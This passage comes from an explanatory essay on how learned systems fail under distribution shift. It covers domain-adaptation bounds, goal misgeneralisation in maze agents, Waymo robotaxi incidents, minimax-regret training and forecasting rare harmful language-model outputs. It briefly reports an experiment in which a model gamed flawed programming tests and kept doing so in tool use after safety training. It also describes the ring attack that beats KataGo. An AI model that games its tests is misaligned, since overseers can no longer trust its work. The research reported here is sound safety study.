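error_new ≤ 0.01 + 0.6 + λ = 0.61 + λ.

Tossing a coin would mislabel only half the apples, so the packer has learned almost nothing. The figure of 0.6 may also be too low, because this way of estimating d tends to understate it. Ben-David and colleagues had the same problem with programs that judged whether product reviews were favourable. When the programs moved from book or DVD reviews to clothing reviews, the distance alone was well above one half. The bound was still useful for comparing sources, since more distant ones led to more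 errors.

The packer can't check λ without correct answers from the new shed. In the soft drinks example, if a program chooses between two names for each drink and the neighbouring state uses them the other way round, the photographs look the same in both states, so d is 0. But any answer that is right in one state is wrong in the other, so λ is 1. No number of unlabelled photographs would reveal this. Ben-David and colleagues assumed that λ was negligible for their reviews, and remarked that anyone with enough labelled data to estimate it properly wouldn't need to adapt an old program.

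The bound is also loose because it is the same for every rule that the program might have learned. Among the four apple rules, the skin rule and the tray rule never disagreed in training, but they disagree on half of the apples at a new shed where workers pick trays at random, so d/2 is 0.5. Since the skin rule is right at both sheds, λ is 0. The bound is therefore 50% for both rules. It is exact for the tray rule, which is wrong half the time, and far too high for the skin rule, which makes no mistakes. This is underspecification again, because the training error and the distance are the same whichever rule the camera has learned.

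A better proof is unlikely to remove the difficulty. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds that bounds of this form seem inevitably to include the training error and the distance between the training inputs and the new ones, and notes that a small distance may still not be enough. But these bounds all describe the worst case, which real systems may seldom come near.

### Accuracy that rises together

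In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 image-recognition programs, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. They scored each program on held-out pictures and on pictures from changed conditions, converted both scores to positions on the bell curve, and plotted one against the other. Mukherjee and colleagues used the same scale to compare unsafe answers.

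The points usually fell close to a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the new scores that the line accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Training pictures | Changed conditions | Programs | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten categories | New photographs gathered in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
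| ImageNet | New photographs gathered in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks with earlier training on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks without earlier training | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

The programs still lost accuracy, often a lot, but by a predictable amount. For CIFAR-10, more training data, longer training or different settings moved a program along the line but not off it.

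A simplified case suggests why. Picture the two classes as two round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. A shift pulls the clouds closer together by a factor α, widens them by a factor γ and pushes them in a random direction. For any rule that separates the clouds with a flat boundary, Miller and colleagues prove that

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy).

When α/γ = 0.7, accuracy falls from 95% to about 87.5%, or from 99% to about 95%. The random push has little effect because, in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to the one direction a given rule uses.

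This proof fails if somebody chooses the push with knowledge of the rules, which may explain why these results look so much better than the earlier ones. Fog and a new batch of photographs do not target a particular cue, whereas Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent's paddle because they had seen that their agent relied on it. A change aimed at one cue harms only the systems that use it, whatever their ordinary scores.

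Changes that aren't designed to cause errors can also break the pattern. One of the collections consists of tissue slides, some with breast cancer, and its test slides come from a hospital that was absent from training. Among networks with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals, accuracy on slides from the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging ten training runs of each network didn't remove the spread. With plain random noise on the CIFAR-10 photographs, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same statistical structure as the photographs, a condition they had derived from their theory.

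*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) collects examples in which programs that did better on held-out data did worse after a shift. One of these tasks was known for shortcuts in its training data, and its tests had severe shifts. The same researchers' question-answering tests had milder shifts and showed the usual positive relation. In other published results, accuracy after the shift rises with held-out accuracy up to a point and then falls.

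*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that mislabelled training data can reverse the usual link between accuracy in training conditions and accuracy outside them, if the inputs also contain nuisance features, which have no bearing on the answer. One explanation is that a network can fit mislabelled examples only by using accidental details of each. The better it fits them, the more its answers depend on details that may change.

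In image recognition, accuracy on ordinary pictures still commonly correlates with accuracy on disturbed ones. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests networks on pictures disturbed in gradual steps, again finds this correlation. Larger networks lost less accuracy, but within one family of networks, size brought no further benefit once the researchers had allowed for accuracy on ordinary pictures.

Drawing such a line, like measuring λ, requires correct answers for cases from the new conditions. Once a few dozen programs have been tested in fog, a developer can forecast how another program will do in fog from its held-out score alone, but this method can't forecast the effect of a change that nobody has tested.

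The line also can't distinguish between programs that have the same score in training conditions but different scores outside them, as D'Amour's fifty image networks did on pixelated pictures. A line through programs of very different quality can fit almost perfectly and still leave such differences unexplained. Even a correct forecast of accuracy may reveal little about individual answers, since two of those networks could score alike on a set of pictures and still disagree on half of them.

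### Drift towards a constant answer

Predicting the answer itself is harder, but there is some regularity here too. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs become stranger, a network's outputs often drift towards one constant answer, close to the best it could give without looking at the input. For a network trained on ten equally common kinds of object, that best answer is a 10% probability for each. Many researchers had assumed that networks give arbitrary and overconfident answers on strange inputs.

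The researchers trained networks on eight collections of images and text, using three different losses. They measured how unfamiliar a new batch was by training a simple program to distinguish it from the training data, much as the packer estimated d. The more easily the program could tell the two apart, the closer the network's answers came to the constant.

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a table of learned weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. During training, the weights adapt to patterns in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns poorly, so its signal weakens from layer to layer until the biases account for most of the output. Kang and colleagues calculated what the later layers produce when they receive no signal, and found that it was close to the best single answer to give for every input. They also proved that the signal can shrink in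 this way in a simplified type of network.

Whether the constant answer is a cautious one depends on the loss. Kang and colleagues show this with a task that pays 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common labels, picking one blindly earns an average of

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5,

so declining is the best blind choice. They trained one network to predict the payment for each option and take the highest. As the pictures became noisier, its predictions approached −3.5 for every label and 0 for declining, and it declined more and more often. An ordinary classifier, trained only to name the object, never declined. The two earned similar amounts on familiar pictures, and the first earned much more on strange ones.

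The comparison favours the first network, because the ordinary classifier could not decline to answer. Its developers could have set it to answer only above 80% confidence, the point at which p − 4(1 − p) becomes positive. But the experiment shows that two systems with equal scores in training can differ in a way their developers could predict from the loss.

In other tasks the constant may be dangerous. A network that learned to steer a car by minimising its average squared error would drift towards the average steering angle, which is roughly straight ahead. That angle is wrong for an unfamiliar bend, and the output does not indicate any uncertainty.

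Some unusual inputs do not produce this drift. Pictures deliberately altered to fool a network produce a stronger signal in it than ordinary ones, and its answers move away from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted as expected when the researchers blurred the faces, but when they scattered stray pixels over the faces, its answers moved the other way, towards higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, the drift stops when an unusual input happens to resemble a cue the network uses, and these are also the cases in which shortcuts cause errors.

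Further training can also make a model more confident in its mistakes on unfamiliar data. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) followed one model through its training using perplexity, a score that heavily penalises confident mistakes. On familiar data, the model's accuracy and confidence rose together. On unfamiliar data, the most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities, and the paper attributes such mismatches to rising confidence. This is compatible with the drift towards caution, which is seen across different inputs to one finished network, but that drift may start from a level of confidence that is already too high.

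### Mazes with two objects

For agents, it is often important to predict which goal they will pursue. An agent with goal misgeneralisation keeps acting skilfully rather than drifting towards a constant answer. Brown and Young, in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict such goals from an agent's training history.

The agents saw a picture of a maze, eight squares by eight, that contained an object. They gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. The object was a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring in black, red or blue, which makes 12 possible objects. The researchers trained one agent on each. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy further on a different red or black object, which added 96 agents. They trained another 190 agents with a second, worthless object in the maze, for a total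 of 298.

The researchers tested each trained agent in mazes with two objects. They added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran each agent in 100 mazes for every pair and recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

Training had rewarded each agent for reaching only one or two particular objects, which left open how it would choose between any others, and it might have chosen erratically. To find out, Brown and Young borrowed the Elo system that ranks chess players. Each object gets a score V for each agent, and the agent should pick A over B with probability

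1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

An agent should pick object A over object B 64% of the time if A's score is 100 points higher, and 91% of the time if it is 400 points higher. If an agent prefers crosses to rings and rings to diamonds, its scores imply that it prefers crosses to diamonds, which can be tested by offering it that pair. The researchers fitted each agent's scores on three quarters of its pairs and predicted the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs.

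This is good evidence that the agents had consistent preferences. But the scores come from watching the same agent choose between about 200 other pairs in the new conditions, so this isn't yet a prediction from training.

The preferences followed fairly regularly from the training objects. Shape usually outweighed colour. For example, an agent trained on a red cross chose crosses of other colours more often than other red objects. There were exceptions, such as an agent trained on a red diamond, which responded more to colour than to shape. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence.

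Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue things and diamonds, although the second stage had never rewarded them. When the two objects shared a feature, the first stage interfered with learning in the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red even more, and crosses much less, than an agent trained on red crosses from the start. Following red already led it to the cross, so the second stage did little to teach it the shape. Gradient starvation produces the same effect in image recognition, where learning one cue limits the learning of another.

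### Simulating how preferences form

To turn these patterns into forecasts, Brown and Young built a model with ten hidden values, as many as there are colours and shapes. Write w for the list of hidden values and φ for a list that marks an object's colour and shape. The object's worth to the agent is then

v = φ · S w,

where S is a table that determines how readily the agent learns about each feature and how far learning about one spills over into others. Given two objects, the model turns their worths, with 0 for reaching neither, into probabilities.

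The model then simulates training. In each stage, the hidden values move in whatever direction makes the simulated agent more likely to reach its goal, until the goal's worth gets to a fixed level, 1/τ. If the goal has worth v₀ at the start of a stage, the values end up close to

w_new = w_old + ((1/τ − v₀) / |Sᵀφ|²) · Sᵀφ.

Each stage starts with the hidden values from the end of the previous one. The term 1/τ − v₀ accounts for the interference between stages, because there is little left to learn about a goal that already has a high value.

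The fitted table gives crosses a strength of 8.9, red 4.5, diamonds 3.5 and black 1.6, which matches both the rule about shape and the exception for the red diamond. If the hidden values start at zero, then after training on a red cross, a blue cross has 63% of the red cross's worth and a red plus sign has 29%. After training on a red diamond instead, a red cross already has 42% of the full worth before the agent has been rewarded for reaching one, so a second stage of training on red crosses can add only the remaining 58%.

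The model uses the same 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. The researchers scored it with a loss that is 0 when its probabilities match the observed choices exactly.

| Forecast | Model | Same model, last stage of training only | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training histories left out of the fitting | 0.153 | 0.207 | 0.368 |
| Two-stage agents, after fitting on one-stage agents | 0.185 | 0.264 | 0.378 |
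| Agents trained with a worthless object, after fitting on the others | 0.154 | 0.190 | 0.366 |

Elo scores fitted directly to each agent's choices left a loss of 0.092, so the model closes about three quarters of the gap between guessing and the best that such scores can do. The result in the middle row is the most impressive, because the model was fitted without any data on the effect of a second stage. Using the whole history clearly improves the predictions, though the order of the stages matters less. A version that treated both stages as simultaneous scored 0.155 on histories left out of the fitting, almost as good as the full model.

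Brown and Young also report that the model correctly predicts the preferred object 87.71% of the time, but they measured this on the same data they used to fit the model. The figure drops to 79.03% when they exclude runs in which the agent reached neither object. The loss was hardly higher for unseen histories than for the fitted ones, so accuracy on unseen histories is probably similar. The predicted probabilities are less accurate than these percentages suggest. For a typical agent and pair of objects, about 20 of the 100 runs would have to end differently to match the prediction.

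### What would carry over to large models

These forecasts depended on a large family of similar agents with known histories and a complete list of the features that could matter, and developers of large models have neither. The researchers had the list because they drew the objects themselves, and they used it even for features that were new to the agents being tested. For example, the model's entries for circles come from other agents' reactions to circles. It has no entry for stars, so it can't make forecasts about them.

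Nobody has such a list for a language model. The nearest equivalent is the 2.1 million features that Wang and colleagues extracted from GPT-4o. A table like S with an entry for every pair of these features would need about two trillion numbers, compared with 55 for the mazes. Researchers would therefore have to choose a few features beforehand, and they could easily choose the wrong ones. In CoinRun, for example, "reach the wall" looked like the right description of the agent's goal until somebody made the wall passable.

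The need for a family of similar systems is less of an obstacle. Training hundreds of large models from scratch would be far too expensive, but fine-tuning hundreds of copies of one model is not. Mukherjee and colleagues made this kind of forecast by fitting curves that relate unsafe answers on one subject to unsafe answers on another. The curves have the same limit as the fog line, since each applies only to a pair of subjects that somebody has already tested.

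The ranking of features probably won't carry over to other types of image network, since Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to the type they used and tested no other. They also trained each agent only once, so some of what the model fails to predict may be due to the random seed. They mention evidence that much longer training might weaken the influence of the more noticeable features and of early goals.

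The persistence of early goals is a better candidate. In Anthropic's experiment with flawed programming tests, safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misbehaviour in chat but left much of it in tests where the model acted through tools. Similarly, the agent that learned to find red crosses still went for blue diamonds. In both cases, the later training never covered the situations where the earlier behaviour appeared, though the mechanisms may differ. Later training can sometimes undo the effects of earlier training. In another experiment, training on 10,000 good conversations almost completely removed the effect of insecure code, even when a cue from the training data was present.

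Large models also go through more training stages than the maze agents did, and the stages are less alike. Every stage in the mazes rewarded reaching an object. A language model first learns to predict text, then to imitate sample conversations, then to earn rewards, and a single set of hidden values may not describe all three. In forecasting, going from one stage to two raised the model's loss from about 0.15 to 0.185. It is unknown whether the errors would keep growing over five or six stages, and Brown and Young leave longer sequences to later work.

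## Measuring and reducing the risk that remains

Developers who can't predict what a system will do in new conditions can still estimate how much failure to expect. The estimate depends on how often the system will meet conditions it wasn't tested in, and so on the fourth premise of the argument for caution, that systems are used in conditions the samples don't cover.

That premise is hard to deny on public roads. The robotaxi company Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles without a person at the wheel by December 2025. Even so, the CBS News article *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists trouble within about a year with a power cut, flooded streets, closed freeway lanes and a night of fireworks, as well as cars passing school buses that had their stop arms out. School buses are common, so that was probably a failure in familiar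 conditions, though nobody outside the company can check what its training contained.

Gaps are also likely because conditions can combine in so many ways. Twenty conditions that can each be present or absent, such as rain, darkness or a broken traffic light, give about a million combinations. Most are rare, but a system in heavy use will encounter some that its developers never tried. Developers can restrict a system to conditions they have tested, as with the camera in its sealed box, but this rarely excludes every untested condition in a changing environment.

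### From a test score to a number of failures

Let q be the share of uses that fall outside the tested conditions. Then

failure rate per use = (1 − q) · (rate in tested conditions) + q · (rate outside them).

Suppose a system has passed 10,000 trials without a failure, which puts its failure rate in tested conditions at about 0.0003 at most. If one use in a thousand falls outside those conditions, and the system fails in half of these cases, then a million uses a day would produce up to 999,000 × 0.0003 ≈ 300 failures in tested conditions and 1,000 × 0.5 = 500 outside them.

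| Change to the example | Failures a day, tested conditions | Failures a day, outside them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | up to 300 | 500 |
| 100,000 trials without a failure, not 10,000 | up to 30 | 500 |
| Half as many uses outside | up to 300 | 250 |
| 5% of outside cases fail, not 50% | up to 300 | 50 |

Ten times as much testing of the same sort would not change the larger number, 500. The numbers are invented, though, and the two columns are not equally well supported. The 300 is an upper limit calculated from the trials, and the true figure could be 3, while the 500 is calculated from two guesses.

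A developer can better estimate q, the share of uses outside the tested conditions, by having people check a sample of recorded uses. If they check 10,000 and find none outside those conditions, q could still be as high as 0.0003. With a million uses a day and a 50% failure rate outside the tested conditions, that would mean up to 150 failures a day. The failure rate itself is harder to estimate, because stress tests measure it only for changes that somebody thought to test. Conditions can also differ slightly or greatly from those tested, so a careful estimate would divide them into several groups, multiply each group's share of uses by its failure rate, and add the results.

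Once a system is in use, its owner can count failures directly. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo representative told city officials in March 2026 that the company's cars had 88% fewer serious-injury crashes in the city than human drivers. A figure like this covers all the conditions the cars met, including unfamiliar ones, which a held-out test can't do. But it comes from the company itself and describes only past conditions.

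### Severity, and copies that fail together

An estimate that includes severity is the sum, across groups, of each group's share of uses times its failure rate times the average harm of one failure. In the example, if a failure outside tested conditions does ten times as much harm on average as one within them, the outside cases contribute 5,000 units of harm a day and the tested ones at most 300.

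Even this leaves out whether failures happen together. Imagine 1,000 delivery robots, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting stuck on any day. On average, one gets stuck each day. If the robots fail independently, the chance that ten or more get stuck on the same day is around one in nine million. Now suppose they get stuck only in a kind of ice storm that comes one day in a thousand and stops all of them. The average is still one a day, but the whole fleet stops about once every three years.

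Copies of a learned system share the same adjustable numbers, so an observation that misleads one will mislead the others. Human drivers also make many mistakes, but they learned separately, so a single misunderstanding seldom affects all of them.

Waymo's cars repeatedly made the same error in the spring of 2026. According to The Washington Times (2026), they drove past signs into closed freeway construction zones in the Phoenix area once on April 11 and five times on April 19, and seven cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18. The recall notice from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), covers 3,871 vehicles for this one software fault. Because the cars share software, one correction can also reach all of them.

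### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Many Waymo cars stopped at intersections and stayed there. The company eventually suspended service and had its cars pull over.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars were already designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. During a large power cut, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. The cars sent so many requests for confirmation that the workers fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the check when it had fewer cars, and says it had worked in smaller power cuts.

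At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that the cars had coped fairly well at first and that the requests had built up in the evening. The Voice of San Francisco reports that just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and that the company recorded 1,593 stoppages. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Frances Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, adds that each stoppage lasted at least two minutes.

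Such a system can fail suddenly, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose all 70 assistants are free and each request takes 30 seconds, so they can answer 140 requests a minute. If 800 cars each request help once every ten minutes, 80 requests arrive per minute and no car waits long. If each car requests help every four minutes, 200 arrive per minute and the queue initially grows by 60 cars a minute. The real timings aren't public, but any fixed staff can answer only a limited number of requests per minute.

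A car asked for help because the input was unfamiliar, and it then waited so long because many cars were asking at once. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, likewise told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The fleet as a whole did face a new condition, since so many cars had probably never encountered so many dark signals at once. Repeated tests of one car at one dark intersection would not have revealed the problem.

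Some cars also blocked each other. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat every car separately.

The harm came largely from delay. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that workers had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. It also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that appears to be the number of stoppages rather than cars. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructing firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. An average rate of stoppages per trip would not reflect most of this harm, because the cars stopped when the city most needed clear streets.

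Most of this evidence comes from Waymo, which hasn't published how many stoppages were due to slow answers rather than other causes. At the hearing, it also declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic. The broad explanation is plausible, since the cars did cross thousands of dark signals, but nobody can calculate the exact share of stoppages due to each cause.

### More varied training

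The simplest way to reduce the risk is to train a system on more kinds of situations. This lowers q, because the training now covers some conditions that it used to leave out, and the system may also do better in conditions that remain outside. The robot models that learned to work with a moved camera are good evidence for the first effect.

The amount of variety needed depends on the task. Moving the coin in only 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the agent's habit of running past it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tests the same idea in three small grid mazes. In one, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. In another, the cheese usually sits on a dish. The third has keys and chests, with three keys and ten chests in most training mazes but ten keys and three chests in the test.

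The researchers trained agents on random mazes and varied the share of mazes in which the intended goal and the easier one called for different behavior, from 0.001% to 10%. In the dish task, agents learned the intended goal once this share reached about 1%. In the other two tasks, it took about 10%. At lower shares, the agents did well on mazes where both goals called for the same behavior but followed the wrong goal where they didn't.

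A few exceptions in training may not be enough, because training judges a policy by its average reward. If the cheese is away from the corner in one maze in a thousand, a mouse that always runs to the corner still gets 99.9% of the available reward. The researchers prove a general version of this. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and training stops at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. A maze is revealing if a policy that is perfect for the wrong goal can lose more than C of the true reward there. If revealing mazes make up a share α of training, with α no larger than ε, and a share β of later use, then some policy passes training, pursues the wrong goal perfectly in use, and earns an average true reward there that is more than β · C below the best possible.

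The theorem shows that the failure is possible, but not that training will produce it. It also suggests that collecting more mazes in the same proportions wouldn't rule out the failure, since α would stay the same.

### Training where the agent falls furthest short

Minimax-regret training changes the proportions automatically. An agent's regret in a maze is the best achievable reward there minus the reward the agent gets. If the cheese is away from the corner in one maze in a thousand, the mouse that always runs to the corner has an average regret of 0.001, but its regret in that one maze is 1. A second program, the adversary, chooses the mazes with the greatest regret, and the agent trains on those. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can keep choosing mazes where the cheese is not in the corner.

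In symbols, the method looks for the policy π that minimises

max over mazes θ of [best reward in θ − reward of π in θ].

The paper's second theorem is that a policy within ε of the best score on this measure is also within ε of the best possible reward in use, for any mixture of mazes. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole maze, so a perfect policy would have zero regret in every maze. A policy within ε of that score has a regret of at most ε in the worst maze, and therefore on average over any collection of mazes. A slightly weaker version covers agents that see only part of the maze.

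This guarantee is much stronger than those that depend on the distance between training and use, but it holds only under strong conditions. The adversary must be able to choose any maze the agent will meet in use, and the reward must be correct in all of them. For example, an adversary can't produce a flooded street in a simulator without water. The agent must also get close to the minimum, which no training method ensures.

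The researchers used two kinds of adversary. One stored and replayed high-regret mazes, and the other also made small edits to them. In the mazes with cheese in the corner, both produced agents that went for the cheese when 1% of the original mazes were revealing, whereas ordinary random training failed at that level. The best combination worked in all three tasks even when only one maze in 100,000 was revealing. When there were no revealing mazes, the method could succeed only if the edits created some.

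The best combination used a program that solved every maze exactly to find the highest achievable reward. Nobody has such a program for driving or conversation. A practical alternative is to use the highest reward the agent has ever earned in a given maze, but if the agent has never found a good solution, its estimated regret will be low. In the task with keys and chests, these estimates misled the editing adversary, which did worse than ordinary random training.

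For now, the method is promising for simulated worlds where developers can generate situations and score them reliably. The results don't show that it would work for a large model.

### Stopping or asking for help

A system could detect situations that its training didn't cover and either stop or request human input. Researchers call this abstention. It requires a detector, a threshold for raising the alarm and a safe action to take next.

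False alarms are a problem because unfamiliar cases are rare. In the example with a million uses a day, 1,000 fall outside tested conditions. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about one alarm in twelve is correct. If the detector is equally good at catching the cases that would fail, it cuts failures outside tested conditions from 500 to 50, but someone has to respond to almost 11,000 alarms a day. These alarms may also arrive unevenly, as in the power cut.

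Detectors of unfamiliar inputs can also miss inputs that cause errors, since the two aren't the same. Trinh and colleagues (2024) let agents in CoinRun and a maze game ask a better-trained agent for help when they seemed to be in an unfamiliar situation. Sophisticated detectors were ineffective at recognising that the goal had moved. A coin in a new place changes the image very little, so it may not register as unusual. A crude rule, asking for help after a long time without finishing the level, worked better. However, it triggers only after the agent has been going wrong for some time, which is too late if the first mistake does the damage.

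Language models can abstain if their instructions permit it. Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) told models using tools that they could quit and should do so if they couldn't rule out harmful consequences. Average safety rose by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. This is encouraging for one added instruction, but the instruction only helps if the model recognises the danger and acts on it, which Claude Mythos 5 did not do in Anthropic's security exercise.

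Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) prove that an agent with access to a mentor can avoid irreversible mistakes while asking for help less and less often, if lessons from one situation carry over to similar ones. The agent has to get an answer when it asks, and many of the cars in San Francisco couldn't get one in time. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said the federal government should make sure there are backup remote operations for catastrophic failures (*Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, carried by the Cyprus Mail, 2026).

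Waymo has instead reduced how often its cars need to ask for help. According to Wang, the company can now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, and the cars can then cross dark intersections without contacting anyone. This should prevent the queue, but it adds some risk of a bad crossing because it removes a human check that Waymo once thought worthwhile.

Abstention works better when it happens before a car is in traffic. A car kept at a depot can't create a hazard by stopping in the middle of an intersection. In November 2026, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service ahead of forecast storms and flooding, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Several of its cars had stalled in heavy rain the week before. The suspension meant a loss of service in Thanksgiving week, and this method only works for conditions that people can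 predict, which excludes events such as a substation fire.

### Looking for failures on purpose

Developers can also search for inputs that make a system fail, instead of waiting for them to turn up. A well-known example involves KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. In Go, two players place black and white stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although human amateurs could easily beat the attacker. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't treat the ring as in danger until it is too late to save it. One of the researchers, a strong amateur,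 learned the attack and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program online without help from a computer.

KataGo had played millions of games against itself, but such positions apparently came up too rarely in those games for it to learn to handle them. Ordinary testing against strong opponents hadn't revealed the problem either.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then studied three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first, made by KataGo's developers, added positions from the attack to its training. The second trained an attacker and a defender against each other over many rounds, and the third was a new Go program with a different kind of network. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but new attackers trained against each repaired program won most of their games. The most reliable new attacks were usually variations on the ring.

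The repairs taught the programs to handle particular versions of the trick, but not to recognize in general when a ring is in danger. Go should be one of the easier settings in which to repair such a fault, because it has fixed rules, perfect simulation and an undisputed winner. Still, this doesn't show that repairs always fail. The attackers could also play against their target as often as they liked, which a system's owner can sometimes prevent.

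Repairs to Waymo's cars have had mixed results. The company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May 2026 and updated their software after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. It later had to pause service in Atlanta when another car did the same, as Engadget notes in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). In November, cars in San Francisco stopped in or near flooded intersections. This may partly be because they were more cautious, since stopping is usually better than driving into deep water. The construction-zone error more clearly persisted after a repair. CBS News reports that cars entered another closed freeway zone in November, after the company had taken corrective action, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways.

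A search for failures doesn't measure how often they will occur. Few ordinary opponents would surround a ring of KataGo's stones by accident. But users who want a system to fail will choose inputs that defeat it, and a fault that once affected one game in a million can then affect every game. The q in the formula for the failure rate therefore depends on who is using the system and what they know.

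### Forecasting rare outputs

A widely used language model answers so many requests that even extremely rare outputs eventually appear, though a test of a few thousand requests may produce none of them. Because the model assigns a probability to every possible answer, researchers can still use such a test to estimate how likely each request was to produce a harmful answer, even when the actual answer was harmless.

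In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues call the probability that a request produces a given behavior its elicitation probability, p. They convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and use a result from the statistics of extremes: among the highest scores, the score tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of its rarity. They fit a line to the riskiest requests in the test and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

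Suppose that one test request in ten has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in a thousand has a probability above 10⁻³. The exponent halves as the requests become a hundred times rarer. If this pattern continues, one request in 100,000 will have a probability above 10^(−1.5), or about 3%, which is far higher than for any request in the test.

The researchers report useful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. They could also forecast how often requests above a given level of risk would occur, even when the test contained none. In some of these trials they tracked the probability of revealing keywords, because any complete answer has a tiny probability. The choice of curve matters a great deal, since a more familiar one, the log-normal, moderately underestimated the extreme values and so severely underestimated the frequency of risky requests.

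*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the same branch of statistics to estimates of how likely each request is to produce harm. If a share s of requests exceeds some level of risk, the chance of meeting at least one of them in n requests is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

If each request independently has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63% over 100,000 requests and over 99.99% over a million. The researchers tested their forecasts on 7,725 requests, made up of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals. They used 30% of the requests to make the estimates and the other 70% to represent later use.

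Both methods draw the test requests and the later ones from the same source. They improve the estimate for rare events within tested conditions, which is the first part of the failure-rate formula, but provide no information about kinds of requests the test left out. For example, some models trained partly on insecure code gave misaligned answers mainly when asked to use a programming template, and someone forecasting from ordinary requests would have had no reason to include that template. Like predictive models of maze agents, these methods work best when somebody already knows which conditions to sample.

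### Residual risk in European law

The EU AI Act regulates residual risk in systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 9 requires the provider to reduce risks by design as far as is technically feasible, control those it can't eliminate, and make sure that the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, is "judged to be acceptable". The provider must consider intended use, reasonably foreseeable misuse, and what it learns once the system is on the market. The Article doesn't set a maximum failure rate, so the provider has to defend its own judgement of what is acceptable.

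An amendment in July 2026 postponed this duty. According to the *National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules for high-risk systems now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. Article 9 doesn't apply directly to self-driving cars, which the Act leaves to the EU's separate vehicle-approval rules.
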